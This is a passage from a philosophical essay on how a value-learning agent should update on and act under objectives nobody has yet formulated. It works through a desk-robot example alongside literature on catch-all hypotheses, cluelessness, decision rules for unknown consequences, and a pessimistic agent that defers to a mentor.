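An agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one, that a coin is fair, with a prior of 0.9. After twenty tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence observed, and that the next toss has a 90% probability of heads. This hypothesis is overfitted because it matches the past tosses perfectly only by having them copied into it. The fair-coin hypothesis gives the same sequence a probability of about one in a million. Even with a prior of 0.001, the new hypothesis ends up more than a thousand times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, so the agent expects heads.

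The next overfitted hypothesis might get only half that prior, but its proposer can make up for this by waiting for one extra toss, since each toss halves the probability that a fair coin would have produced the whole sequence. Earlier additions also become less probable relative to the latest one, provided they never assign the next outcome a probability close to 1. The agent's predictions therefore keep going wrong, although the true hypothesis has been on its list with a fixed prior all along. As Sterkenburg and de Heide point out, later theories here get too much probability, the opposite of Earman's worry that a shrinking reserve would leave them too little.

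Their repair changes the likelihood of new hypotheses. When a hypothesis arrives after t observations, the agent doesn't ask how well it fits them. It sets the hypothesis's likelihood on those observations equal to the product of its own past predictions:

P(e₁, …, eₜ | new hypothesis) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₜ

where q₁ is the probability that the agent gave to the first observation just before it happened, and so on. The newcomer enters as if it had predicted exactly as well as the agent, so its posterior on arrival is the same as its prior. From then on it makes its own predictions, and the agent judges it by those. The idea comes from research on online learning, in which a program combines the forecasts of several experts, some of whom may abstain for a time.

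Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this change, together with a limited reserve, restores the guarantee. Once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis, the agent's predictions of the next observation converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, even if false hypotheses never stop arriving. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether the same holds for predictions about longer stretches of the future.

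### What the repair costs

The repair removes the feature that made the hybrid attractive. Before the inspector thought of contaminated strips, she gave five positives a probability of 0.00016. The repair uses that same probability for five positives under the new hypothesis, so the old results don't distinguish it from the others. Its posterior is 1%, compared with 98% under the hybrid.

She now has to order more food. Each further positive is five times as probable if the strips are contaminated as if the kitchen is careless. After three more positives, the probability that the strips are contaminated rises to about 56%, and after five, to 97%. She has to repeat the whole experiment to reach roughly the conclusion she could have drawn from the first one.

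Under the same rule, the drift in Mercury's orbit would not support Einstein's theory of gravity. Glymour considered this apparent consequence of Bayesianism a defect, but the repair requires it.

Sterkenburg and de Heide regard the neutral treatment of old evidence as reasonable even apart from the guarantee it provides. If the evidence prompted the hypothesis, counting it again in the hypothesis's favour may count it twice. This is a good objection to the hypothesis about the twenty tosses, because its author copied it from the results. The objection is much weaker against the hypothesis of contaminated strips, which the inspector could have described before testing any dishes. It is also weak against Einstein's theory, which has no quantity he could have adjusted to match Mercury's drift.

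### The desk robot gains a feature

Both rules can be applied to the robot after its owner has taken one sheet off the pile and put it back. As before, the priors are 0.6 for speed, 0.3 for neatness and 0.1 for the catch-all, and the correction has a probability of 0.02 under speed and 0.05 under neatness. Engineers then give the robot a feature for the order of the papers and add "keep the papers in order" to its list of objectives. The new objective gets a prior of 0.05, taken from the catch-all, and the correction has a probability of 0.5 under this objective.

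The hybrid rule multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood, which gives 0.012 for speed, 0.015 for neatness and 0.025 for order. Dividing by the total gives order a probability of 48%. For order, the repair instead uses the probability that the robot had assigned to the correction, which was 0.027/0.9, or 0.03. Order's product is then 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.0015, and its probability is 5%. All the percentages below are calculated assuming that the owner's objective is on the list and that her corrections are independent of one another given that objective.

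| | Speed | Neatness | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction, before the new objective | 44% | 56% | not listed |
| New objective added, hybrid rule | 23% | 29% | 48% |
| New objective added, repair | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| After a second correction, hybrid rule | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After a second correction, repair | 14% | 43% | 43% |

A third correction would bring the probability of order to 99% under the hybrid rule and 90% under the repair. The repair therefore means one or two extra interruptions for this owner, because a single correction is strong evidence here. The delay could be much longer if corrections were rarer or weaker evidence.

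Which rule is better depends on where the new objective came from. If an engineer learned about the papers by interviewing the owner, without looking at the robot's log, the logged correction is a fair test and the robot should count it. Engineers are also unlikely to supply new objectives endlessly, and the convergence failure occurs only if someone or something does. But a program that searches thousands of formulas for one that fits the log could produce a new overfitted objective every night, and the repair would prevent each of them from starting with an undeserved advantage. As a compromise, the program could search one half of the log and score its proposals on the other half, so that some old evidence still counts.

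The engineers also have to determine how the new objective relates to the old ones, as Mahtani's coin shows. If they had thought of ordered papers as one kind of neatness, the new objective's probability should come out of neatness alone, just as Stonehenge's probability comes out of the lion's. But the robot's neatness objective has a fixed scoring function, and order scores the desk differently, so order is a rival objective even if the word "neatness" suggests otherwise. This relation is easier to determine for a learner whose hypotheses have exact contents than for a person reasoning with ordinary words.

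The new feature changes the evidence as well as the list of hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the set of possible observations fixed and leave changes to it for further research. With its old features, the robot could record the correction only as a sheet leaving the pile. Suppose it also kept its camera images, and the new feature lets it see in them that the owner returned the sheet to its exact place in a row of ten. If she had wanted speed or neatness, she would have been equally likely to put it in any of the ten places, so the likelihoods under those two hypotheses drop to 0.002 and 0.005. The likelihood under order is still 0.5. The hybrid rule then raises the probability of order from 48% to 90%.

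The images could also change the ratio between the old objectives. Suppose the papers had been lying in order of size, which a neat owner would also restore. The likelihood under neatness is then still 0.05, while under speed it is 0.002, and neatness goes from 1.25 times as probable as speed to 12.5 times. This resembles the case of the foreign film, in which a new property favours one old possibility over another, but the two-step description that Steele and Stefánsson found artificial there fits well here. The robot first gains the feature, which does not change the ratio, and then learns from images it could not interpret before.

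The repair cannot use the images in this way to support the new objective, because it reuses the robot's past predictions and the robot never predicted where in the row the sheet would go.

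## Whether the reserved probability changes which action is best

Until someone formulates the missing objective, the desk robot has to act while 0.1 of its probability is on a catch-all that gives no score to any action. Whether this changes its choice depends on which scores belong in the catch-all's empty column of the robot's table.

### One extra term in the sum

Write Uᵢ(a) for the utility of action a under the explicit objective θᵢ, and r for the residual credence. Let V(a) be the average utility of a if no explicit objective is true. The expected utility of a is then

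EU(a) = P(θ₁) U₁(a) + … + P(θₙ) Uₙ(a) + r V(a)

Like the catch-all's likelihood, V(a) is a weighted average over the unlisted objectives, so the robot can't calculate it.

With credences of 0.6 in speed and 0.3 in neatness, the explicit terms add up to 7.2 for clearing the desk, 6.3 for stacking the papers and 1.8 for asking. Asking therefore beats clearing only if

1.8 + 0.1 V(ask) > 7.2 + 0.1 V(clear)

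which means that V(ask) − V(clear) must be greater than 54. The known utilities run from 2 to 10, so no known objective can separate two actions by more than 8. The catch-all would have to favour asking by almost seven times that much.

The threshold depends heavily on how much probability is reserved. In the table below, speed and neatness still split the rest two to one.

| Reserve | Clearing's lead over asking in the explicit terms | Advantage asking needs under the catch-all |
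|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.94 | 594 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 54 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 14 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 2.6 |

If the missing objective's utilities also lay between 2 and 10, asking could not beat clearing unless the reserve exceeded about 43%. Stacking is closer to clearing in expected utility. At a reserve of 10%, it becomes the better action if its utility under the catch-all is more than 9 units higher than clearing's.

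Evidence can change the threshold greatly. If the owner puts a sheet back and this correction has a probability of 0.5 under the catch-all, the reserve rises to 65% and stacking becomes the best action in the explicit terms. Asking then needs an advantage of only about 3 units over stacking. But if the correction has a probability of 0.01 under the catch-all, the reserve falls to about 4% and asking needs an advantage of 153 units. The correction also changes V, because it favours the unlisted objectives under which the owner would object to stacking. The robot has neither the likelihood nor the value, and its best action can depend on either.

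### When the term cancels

Suppose V is 5 for every action. The totals are then 7.7 for clearing, 6.8 for stacking and 2.3 for asking, so clearing still leads asking by 5.4. The gap would be the same if V were −1,000 for every action. When V is the same for every action, the reserved probability doesn't change which action is best, even if the robot's residual credence is 0.9, as long as its credences in speed and neatness keep their original ratio.

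The usual argument for equal values is that the robot has no idea what the missing objective is, so it has no reason to think that the objective favours one action over another. This becomes a calculation if, for every missing objective that gives asking 9 and clearing 1, an equally probable one gives asking 1 and clearing 9. Each action then averages 5.

That balance is a substantial claim about people. Far more owners want their papers in order than want them muddled. A robot that knows even this much about people has reason to doubt that the two averages are equal, even though it doesn't know V for either action.

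However, the reserved probability can leave the best action unchanged even if the actions are not equally valuable under the catch-all. Clearing remains best as long as, under the catch-all, stacking is worth less than 9 units more than clearing and asking is worth less than 54 units more. So a designer who wants to ignore the catch-all at this desk only needs to argue that the differences in V are below these limits.

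### Knowing which way an unknown objective leans

If V differs between actions enough to matter, the robot can use that difference only if it knows something about the missing objective. De Canson's wrapped book example shows that such knowledge is possible, though it seems contradictory. The robot needs to know only the difference between V(ask) and V(clear), not either value.

One candidate is that irreversible changes are usually worse if the agent making them has misunderstood what matters. Leaving the papers alone preserves every arrangement the owner might care about, including ones the robot can't detect, while clearing the desk destroys many of them. If she wants something other than speed or neatness, this is a reason to expect that she would prefer the papers left where they were.

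It shows which way the comparison shifts, but not by how much. Suppose that, under the missing objective, leaving the papers is better by 8 units on average, the widest gap that any known objective allows. Asking then gains 0.8, but it was behind by 5.4, so the robot still clears the desk.

A small reserve is more likely to affect a choice between similar actions, such as how the robot does a job, than whether it does the job at all. Suppose the robot can clear the desk by recycling the papers or by putting them in a box. Boxing takes slightly longer, so its explicit terms add up to 6.9, against 7.2 for recycling. Without the reserve, the robot would recycle the papers. With it, the robot should box them if the catch-all favours boxing by more than 3 units, which is easy to believe because almost any objective that involves the papers will favour keeping them.

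Leaving things alone is sometimes the irreversible choice, as when coffee is spreading across a desk toward some papers. A robot that considers only how its own actions would change the desk's present state would miss this, so it has to predict what will happen if it does nothing.

A robot may also be unable to tell which of its actions are reversible. The desk robot could clear away thirty loose sheets and later put them back. Every feature it measures would return to its old value, so it would register no lasting change, even though the original order of the papers was lost. It might do better with a cruder measure, such as how many objects it has moved, because leaving a sheet untouched preserves even the properties that the robot's model leaves out.

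Records from other homes could help estimate the size of V(ask) − V(clear) as well as its sign. If engineers have found a missing objective in 200 homes, they can ask those owners how much better or worse it would have been for the robot to wait. The average answer is an estimate of the difference that doesn't require the robot to know this owner's objective. The estimate leaves out omissions that nobody has found, and it requires the owners to answer in the same units as the robot's table.

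### Units for an objective nobody has described

The figure of 54 assumes that one unit under the catch-all is worth as much as one unit under speed. But a utility function has no natural unit. If we multiply all its scores by three, it still represents the same preferences, including those between gambles.

The scale of the scores can affect the robot's choice even among the known objectives. If we triple the scores under neatness, the explicit terms become 9.6 for clearing, 11.7 for stacking and 3 for asking, so the robot stacks the papers. An owner who wants neatness still ranks the three actions as before, and the robot is no more confident that she wants it. The change affects only how much the robot thinks is at stake if she does. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same difficulty when they compare stakes across moral theories, and they call it the problem of intertheoretic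 comparison.

Designers can try to put explicit objectives on a common scale, perhaps by letting one unit stand for one dollar. An owner who wants speed would then pay $8 to have her desk cleared instead of being asked about it. Every hypothesis is about the same owner, so the designers avoid the problem of using money to compare a rich person's wishes with a poor person's. They can describe what she would be like if she wanted neatness, and estimate what she would pay for it. They can't do this for an objective that nobody has thought of, because they have no description of an owner who wants it.

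A designer might instead rescale every objective so that the best available action scores 10 and the worst scores 0. No missing objective could then favour asking by more than 10 units, far less than it would need to make asking the best action at a reserve of 10%. But the rule sets this limit by assumption, and it gives the same weight to an owner who slightly prefers the blue folder on top and an owner whose papers are exhibits for a trial tomorrow.

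Suppose one missing objective in ten is like the trial, with the owner willing to pay $1,000 to keep the papers undisturbed, and the other nine don't favour either action. In dollars, V(ask) − V(clear) averages 100, so the robot should ask. If each objective is instead scaled so that its best action scores 10 and its worst scores 0, the average is 1, and the robot should clear the desk. The robot's beliefs about what owners want are the same in both cases. An advantage of 54 units is impossible on the scale from 0 to 10 but ordinary in dollars, and the designers can't tell from the catch-all which scale to use.

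### From an unknown value to an undecided choice

The best action can sometimes be identified even when the values under the catch-all are unknown. If the designers can argue that any two actions differ by at most 8 units under the catch-all, the reserved probability can shift a comparison by at most 0.8, and clearing remains best because it leads stacking by 0.9. If the limit is 20 units, the choice between clearing and stacking is undecided, but both still beat asking. All three comparisons are open only if the limit is above 54 units.

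Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, explores what happens in charitable giving if no such limit is available. He argues that the indirect effects of choices made by effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, are both overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. He combines this with the maximality rule, which permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability distribution the evidence allows. On these assumptions, many of the rankings of causes that effective altruists have proposed are hard to defend.

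In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) extends the argument to consequences that nobody has thought of and those that people can describe only coarsely. He replaces expected value with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. An agent lists the possibilities it knows about, adds a catch-all, and considers every plausible way of assigning precise values and probabilities to them. Each assignment gives an action an expected value, so each action has a set of expected values. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every assignment.

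Suppose the robot knows only that V(clear) is between −60 and 10 and V(ask) is between −10 and 20, and it can't rule out any combination. The expected utility is then between 1.2 and 8.2 for clearing the desk and between 0.8 and 3.8 for asking. Asking could be better than clearing by up to 2.6 or worse by up to 7.4, so neither action is better under every combination.

The two actions aren't equally good either. If they were, a small bonus would decide between them. Suppose the owner enjoys being asked, which adds 1 to the total for asking. Asking could now be better by up to 3.6 or worse by up to 6.4, so we still can't tell which action is better. DiGiovanni concludes that agents in this position should suspend judgment. He doesn't accept a vague hunch as a tiebreaker, because a hunch is just more evidence to weigh against the rest.

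### Why the unknowns needn't balance

DiGiovanni argues against the reply that good and bad unknowns cancel out on average. He says that not knowing whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall is different from having a reason to think they balance exactly. He adds that becoming aware of a new possibility should change an agent's beliefs about the ones it is still unaware of, so good and bad unknowns would no longer balance.

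The desk robot example shows that it is hard to keep treating the catch-all as neutral. Suppose the robot's reserve of 0.1 is neutral between asking and clearing. Engineers then add the order of the papers to its list of objectives, with a credence of 0.05 taken from the reserve, and this objective favours asking by 8 units. If the robot treats the remaining 0.05 as neutral, the original 0.1 now favours asking by 4 units on average, even though the engineers have only described half of it. To preserve the original balance, the other half would have to favour clearing by 8 units.

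A defender of symmetry could say that the robot's first judgment averaged over different discoveries, some of which would have favoured clearing. That makes the first judgment coherent, but the robot still has to decide what the actual discovery implies about the rest of the catch-all. There may be more objectives like the one discovered, or the engineers may have now found the main reason to leave papers alone. Exact balance after the discovery would be a coincidence, and the robot has no clear way to estimate how far the balance has shifted.

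People also discover possibilities in a biased way. DiGiovanni suggests, for example, that they may be more likely to consider possibilities they find interesting. He doesn't claim to know whether the overall bias makes actions look better or worse than they are, and he treats this uncertainty as a further reason for imprecision.

In value learning, designers may be able to tell the direction of a bias. They tend to list objectives that are easy to measure, such as elapsed time and the number of loose sheets, so a larger share of the missing ones are probably hard to measure. If a robot that can't measure something is more likely to damage it by acting than by waiting, the catch-all probably favours waiting. This reasoning is a better guide than assuming that the missing objectives balance out, though it doesn't give the size of the effect.

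### The standard of justification and its critics

DiGiovanni argues from three premises that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on purely impartial grounds. The first is that people are justified in preferring action A to action B because of their overall consequences only if they in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would assign A the higher expected value. The second is that they have no basis for this expectation if they understand the consequences too coarsely. The third is that they do understand them too coarsely when the consequences include effects on everyone across the cosmos.

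Several replies to this argument in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 2026) criticized its first premise as too demanding. People seem able to have good reasons for a choice without any view about what a far more capable version of themselves would conclude. In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) argues that someone can have consequentialist reasons to prefer an action even if its expected value isn't better on every distribution, especially once practical considerations count.

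DiGiovanni doesn't require anyone to calculate a precise expected value. He answers those who would rely on simple rules by arguing that a rule favouring A gives a reason to think A has better consequences only if there is also a reason to think the rule tracks consequences. That demand is fair, but it is less clear that a reason for trusting the rule must hold under every admissible distribution.

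In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) gives a case in which the standard seems to forbid a reasonable preference. Someone is so ignorant about a proposition X that its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. They can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. The first bet saves fewer than one life on average if the probability of X is below 1%, and the second does if it is above 99%. By the first premise, neither bet is justifiably preferable to saving one life for certain. Yet whatever the probability of X, one of the bets saves at least 50 lives on average, so saving one for certain is never the best option, and it seems wrong to choose it.

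The problem is sharper if the person tosses a coin and takes the first bet on heads and the second on tails. The expected number of lives saved is then 50, whatever the probability of X. This beats saving one life for certain on every distribution, so even DiGiovanni's own rule supports preferring the coin toss. Thornley draws on a general theorem that, under standard conditions, if an action isn't best on any admissible distribution, some random mixture of the alternatives beats it on all of them. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one distribution.

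The desk robot could use this result. Suppose it can also clear half the desk. The explicit terms for this option total 3.6, and its value under the missing objective is exactly halfway between the values of clearing the whole desk and asking. A coin toss between clearing the whole desk and asking has the same expected value under the missing objective, but its explicit terms total 4.5. The robot can therefore reject clearing half the desk without knowing anything about V, because the coin toss is always better by 0.9. But it still can't choose between clearing the whole desk and asking, because each is best for some values of V, and the recommended rule permits both.

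It is also hard to find real actions that the theorem excludes. Thornley originally proposed a $5 donation to a charity as an example, arguing that nobody could have a reason to think it better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that an action can fail to be better than its neighbours without being worse than them, and Thornley agreed that the test doesn't rule out actions.

The essay won the forum's competition, which had 76 entries. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report the judges' comments. One judge, Jesse Clifton, objected that being best on one distribution is weak support for an action, since the same action may look terrible on another. In the discussion under the essay, Clifton also noted that randomising has an odd result, because the person no longer prefers the chosen bet to the sure life once the coin has landed.

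Magnus Vinding objected to the maximality rule because a single distribution that ranks two actions the other way can remove an otherwise clear preference. He suggested measuring preference by degree, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the desk robot, the midpoints are 4.7 for clearing and 2.3 for asking, and the half-widths are 3.5 and 1.5, so the result is 0.48 in favour of clearing.

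This recovers a verdict, but one that depends on where the ranges end. If V(clear) could be as low as −120 instead of −60, the midpoint for clearing would fall to 1.7 and the measure would slightly favour asking. Clifton also worried that the boundaries are too vague in practice to support even a graded answer.

The other joint second-place essay defended bracketing, the idea that people should base decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. In its version, one works out which option is better for each affected person and sets aside the people for whom there is no answer. If a robot has one owner and it is unclear which option is better for her, the robot has nobody else to consider. DiGiovanni, another of the judges, would rather count moments of a person's life than whole persons. On that version, the robot might clear the desk because this suits the owner for the next five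 minutes, and ignore next week because it can't tell what she will want then. This would favour whatever part of her life is easiest to predict.

According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges saw some promise in these approaches but did not significantly change their minds. The judges' verdict has limited value as an independent assessment because two of the three, including Mogensen, had published versions of the argument being challenged.

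### A machine with one person to serve

Much of the argument for suspended judgment depends on the enormous scope of impartial altruism. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their intuitive comparisons if they understand how their actions produce consequences and have a record of success in similar situations. He does not extend this trust to comparisons that depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

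The desk robot can apply this test with the numbers above. In a home where the worst mistake with the papers would cost the owner about $20, every plausible value of V still favors clearing over asking, so the robot has no reason to suspend judgment between them. In a lawyer's office, where the papers might be exhibits, plausible values of V fall on both sides of the threshold, so the same reserved probability could leave the choice open.

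The robot's ignorance also differs from that of an impartial altruist, who may know what matters, such as the welfare of everyone affected, but can't foresee how an action will affect it. The robot can predict quite well where the papers will end up, but it doesn't know how much the owner will mind. She can often tell it if it interrupts her to ask, whereas nobody can tell a donor how a gift will affect the distant future. If her answer would lead the robot to do what she wants, V(ask) should include that benefit, which is a better reason to expect V(ask) to be high than any general argument about unknown objectives.

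DiGiovanni points out that people who suspend judgment about the impartial good can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. But a value learner that only maximises expected utility has no other values to act on, and it can't avoid choosing, because leaving the papers where they are is also an option. If clearing and asking are incomparable, the robot has no more reason to ask than to clear, even though asking is more cautious. Designers who want it to ask in such cases have to build that in, either by stipulating a value for the unknown or by making the robot defer to its owner.

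## Decision rules that assign a value to unknown objectives

The desk robot needs numbers for the empty column of its table, and its designers could stipulate them. Economists have studied people who seem to do something similar. A patient choosing between an old drug and a new one may worry about side effects that no doctor has ever described, and this worry can decide the choice even though the patient can't say what those side effects would be.

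### A utility for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, model such a patient. People in this model expect discoveries, whereas those in their earlier work on reverse Bayesianism only revised their beliefs after one. Each drug may lead to success, failure or x, which stands for "none of the known consequences".

Standard theories infer utilities from preferences among all conceivable options, which would include receiving x for certain. Nobody could honour such an offer, because there may be no unknown side effect to deliver. Karni and Vierø therefore let an option deliver x only in states of the world where at least one available action leads to something new. Their axioms, in words, are these:

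- Preferences are consistent, a small enough change in probabilities never reverses a strict preference, and mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their ranking.
- Only the chance of each consequence in each state matters, however the randomising works.
- People rank consequences the same way in every state where those consequences are possible, and an option improves if its result in one state improves.
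- People are not indifferent among all options.
- The ranking of x against known consequences doesn't depend on what an option pays in the states where nothing new happens.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if maximising

EU(a) = P(a leads to c₁) u(c₁) + P(a leads to c₂) u(c₂) + … + P(a leads to x) u(x)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the known consequences. The number u(x) represents the person's attitude to the unknown, with higher values for excitement and lower ones for fear.

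Suppose the old drug works 70% of the time and otherwise fails. The new one works 75% of the time, fails 15% of the time and does something unforeseen in the remaining 10%. If success is worth 10 and failure 0, the old drug is worth 7 and the new one 7.5 + 0.1u(x), where u(x) is the value the patient assigns to the unforeseen outcome. The patient should therefore take the new drug unless u(x) is below −5. A patient whose u(x) is −20 would bet that the new drug is more likely to work and still take the old one. Karni and Vierø suggest looking for this combination of choices to tell whether someone takes unknown consequences into account.

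They contrast their theory with one by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which a bad surprise is worse than every known consequence. Any option open to bad surprises then ranks below every option free of surprises, however unlikely the surprise seems. A finite u(x) avoids this, because the patient weighs it by its probability.

A patient's u(x) summarises choices the patient was already inclined to make, and an observer could measure it by offering bets. A robot has no such inclinations until somebody builds them in, so the theorem gives its designers no reason to set u(x) to −20 rather than 5. They could ask the owner, who may be able to say how much she would mind being misunderstood even if she doesn't know what the robot will misunderstand.

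Even with her answer, a single utility for the unknown won't affect the robot's choice if every action has the same 10% chance of leading to it, because it adds the same amount to each action's expected utility. The patient's choice depends on u(x) only because the new drug is more likely than the old one to do something unforeseen.

### A chance of surprise for each action

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, build this difference into a theory of agents that are unsure what their actions cause. Such an agent assigns probabilities to several causal models but suspects that something may happen that none of them can explain. It has an estimate ξ(a) of the chance that action a will produce such a surprise, and a single value v* for surprises in general. The value of the action is

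ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) E(a)

where E(a) is its ordinary expected value, including the value of anything the agent expects to learn.

One of their examples is an imaginary tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe never skips a day, so it never sees evidence against the belief. It values a day with prayer at 9 and a day without it at 0. If the tribe thinks skipping has a 20% chance of producing a surprise and praying has none, then, ignoring later days, it will skip only if v*, the value assigned to a surprise, is above 45. Maximizing ordinary expected utility would keep the tribe praying forever, but curiosity this strong would lead it to discover its mistake.

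For the desk robot, let ξ be the chance that an action affects something the owner cares about that isn't on the robot's list, and let E be the action's expected value if the list is complete. Clearing the desk disturbs the most, and asking disturbs almost nothing. The table also includes a fourth action, emptying the drawers onto the floor.

| Action | E | ξ | v* = 20 | v* = 0 | v* = −20 | v* = −100 |
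|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the desk | 8 | 10% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | −2.8 |
| Stack the papers | 7 | 6% | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Leave them and ask | 2 | 1% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Empty the drawers | 1 | 50% | 10.5 | 0.5 | −9.5 | −49.5 |

As v* falls, the best action changes from emptying the drawers to clearing the desk, then to stacking the papers and finally to asking, even though the robot's beliefs are the same in all four columns. A higher chance of surprise makes an action more attractive if v* is above the action's ordinary value and less attractive if v* is below it. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that novelty appeals to their agent only when the known options are poor.

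Curiosity is useful to the tribe because its members learn from surprises. The desk robot could also learn something by emptying the drawers, but it might damage something. It could learn from a surprising answer from the owner with little risk of damage. A rule that uses a single v* gives both surprises the same value.

In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) drops the assumption that the unknown has a single utility. People may expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology but bad ones in warfare. They may even accept one vaccine and refuse another with the same scientific description, because they expect different surprises from the two. These preferences look contradictory if the unknown has only one utility. In Vierø's theory, a person's attitude to the unknown depends on both the action and the state of the world. An observer can then find out whether someone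 distinguishes between kinds of unknown, but not how many kinds they distinguish.

This approach describes people better but gives designers less guidance. They have to supply a separate value for each action, and these are the values they lacked to begin with. If every action has some chance of leading to the unknown, designers can make any action rank best by choosing suitable values. They also have to supply the chances of surprise, because Halpern and colleagues give their agent a function for updating ξ but don't specify its form.

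### Planning for the worst objective

Designers who can't justify a single number could give the robot a range and have it plan for the lowest value. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) shows how a limited language can produce a range of probabilities. Someone who describes oil prices only in steps of $10 hears that the price is between ¥500 and ¥700, which is $75 to $105 at the paper's exchange rate. The closest narrower statement they can make is "$80 to $100", and the closest wider one is "$70 to $110". If these have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the probability of the original statement is between those two numbers.

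The desk robot can't express "the papers are still in order", but "no sheet has moved" implies it. If the robot asks, the papers are certain to stay in order, whereas if it clears the desk, the probability that they do could be anything from 0 to 1. A cautious robot would ask, but only if somebody had already told it that order might matter and that unmoved sheets stay in order.

The maximin rule selects the action whose lowest score under any objective is highest. Under speed and neatness, the lowest scores are 4 for clearing, 6 for stacking and 2 for asking, so the robot stacks the papers. To include the catch-all, the designers must decide how bad each action could be under an unlisted objective. If they set no limit, the rule can't rank the actions. If they set limits of −60 for clearing and stacking and −10 for asking, the robot asks, even if its residual credence is one in a billion.

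A milder rule multiplies these worst values by the residual credence and adds the terms for the explicit hypotheses. With a residual credence of 10%, clearing scores 1.2, asking 0.8 and stacking 0.3, so the robot clears the desk. If the designers lower the limit for clearing and stacking from −60 to −65, clearing falls to 0.7 and the robot asks instead. It is hard to see what evidence could justify one limit over the other.

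Worst-case rules can also remove any incentive to do well. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained to maximise their expected score in the worst environment did not become capable in any environment. Such an agent gains nothing by raising its score in other environments above the best it can achieve in the worst one. The same can happen with objectives if the robot's set includes an owner so hard to please that every action scores −100. She is then always the worst case, so all the actions tie.

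Minimising regret solves this problem. For each objective, the robot measures how far each action falls short of the best one, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The owner who can't be pleased no longer affects the choice, because every action scores the same under her objective. Across the speed and neatness objectives, the largest shortfalls are 5 for clearing, 4 for stacking and 8 for asking, so the robot stacks. To include the catch-all, the designers would still have to estimate how far each action could fall short under an objective that nobody has described.

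Even without a catch-all hypothesis, a robot can sometimes be cautious about something its reward function omits. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the places she had in mind, rather than following it literally. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in training, so both remain plausible, and a risk-averse robot goes around the lava. The paper also tests a version in which the designer had built no lava detector, and the robot still avoided lava by reasoning from its raw observations.

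This works because lava looks different to the robot from grass and dirt, but the desk robot can't see whether papers are ordered or muddled. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) got its best results by subtracting the variance of an action's reward from its expected reward, though the robot took very safe routes with much smaller rewards while it was still unsure. If the desk robot applied this rule to speed and neatness, clearing would score 8 − 8 = 0, stacking 7 − 2 = 5 and asking 2 − 0 = 2. It would stack the papers, which can destroy their order as thoroughly as clearing them. Stacking looks safe because its rewards under the two listed objectives are similar, but that similarity is no evidence about its reward under an unlisted one.

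### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a safety guarantee for a worst-case agent. The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed share β, such as 95%.
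2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.
3. It hands the decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person, if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Suppose some event E, such as a fire, has never happened. For the true model of the world, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because E has never happened, the twin has predicted everything as well as the true model, and evidence can't separate them. If β is high enough, the twin is among the models that the agent keeps. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

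1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the twin's prior probability. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The true reward doesn't have to depend on E either, because the twin predicts zero reward after E whatever the true reward measures.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. If a mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, one of which yields twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to outperform the mentor by choosing the better action more than half the time.

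The guarantee depends on β being high enough for the event. If the twin has a prior of one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. At a β of 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Designers can calculate the right β for a particular event, but for events they haven't imagined, they have to guess how small the twin's prior might be. A long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision can help by raising the probability of both the true model and its twin.

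Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true model is in the agent's model class. They point out that the class could contain every computable model, which makes the assumption mild, but no real computer could carry out the calculation. The unknown unknowns in their title are unknown only to the designers. The agent has an explicit hypothesis for each and no catch-all.

For the desk robot, E has to be an event it can detect from its record of actions and observations. "The papers are out of order" doesn't qualify if the robot counts only loose sheets, but "the robot has moved a sheet" does. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would therefore probably leave the papers alone until the owner, as mentor, had moved a sheet. After that, the guarantee for this event would no longer protect the papers' order, because moving sheets would have a precedent. The guarantee also applies to welcome events, so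 if nobody has ever filed the owner's papers correctly, the robot probably won't be the first to do it.

### Keeping changes reversible

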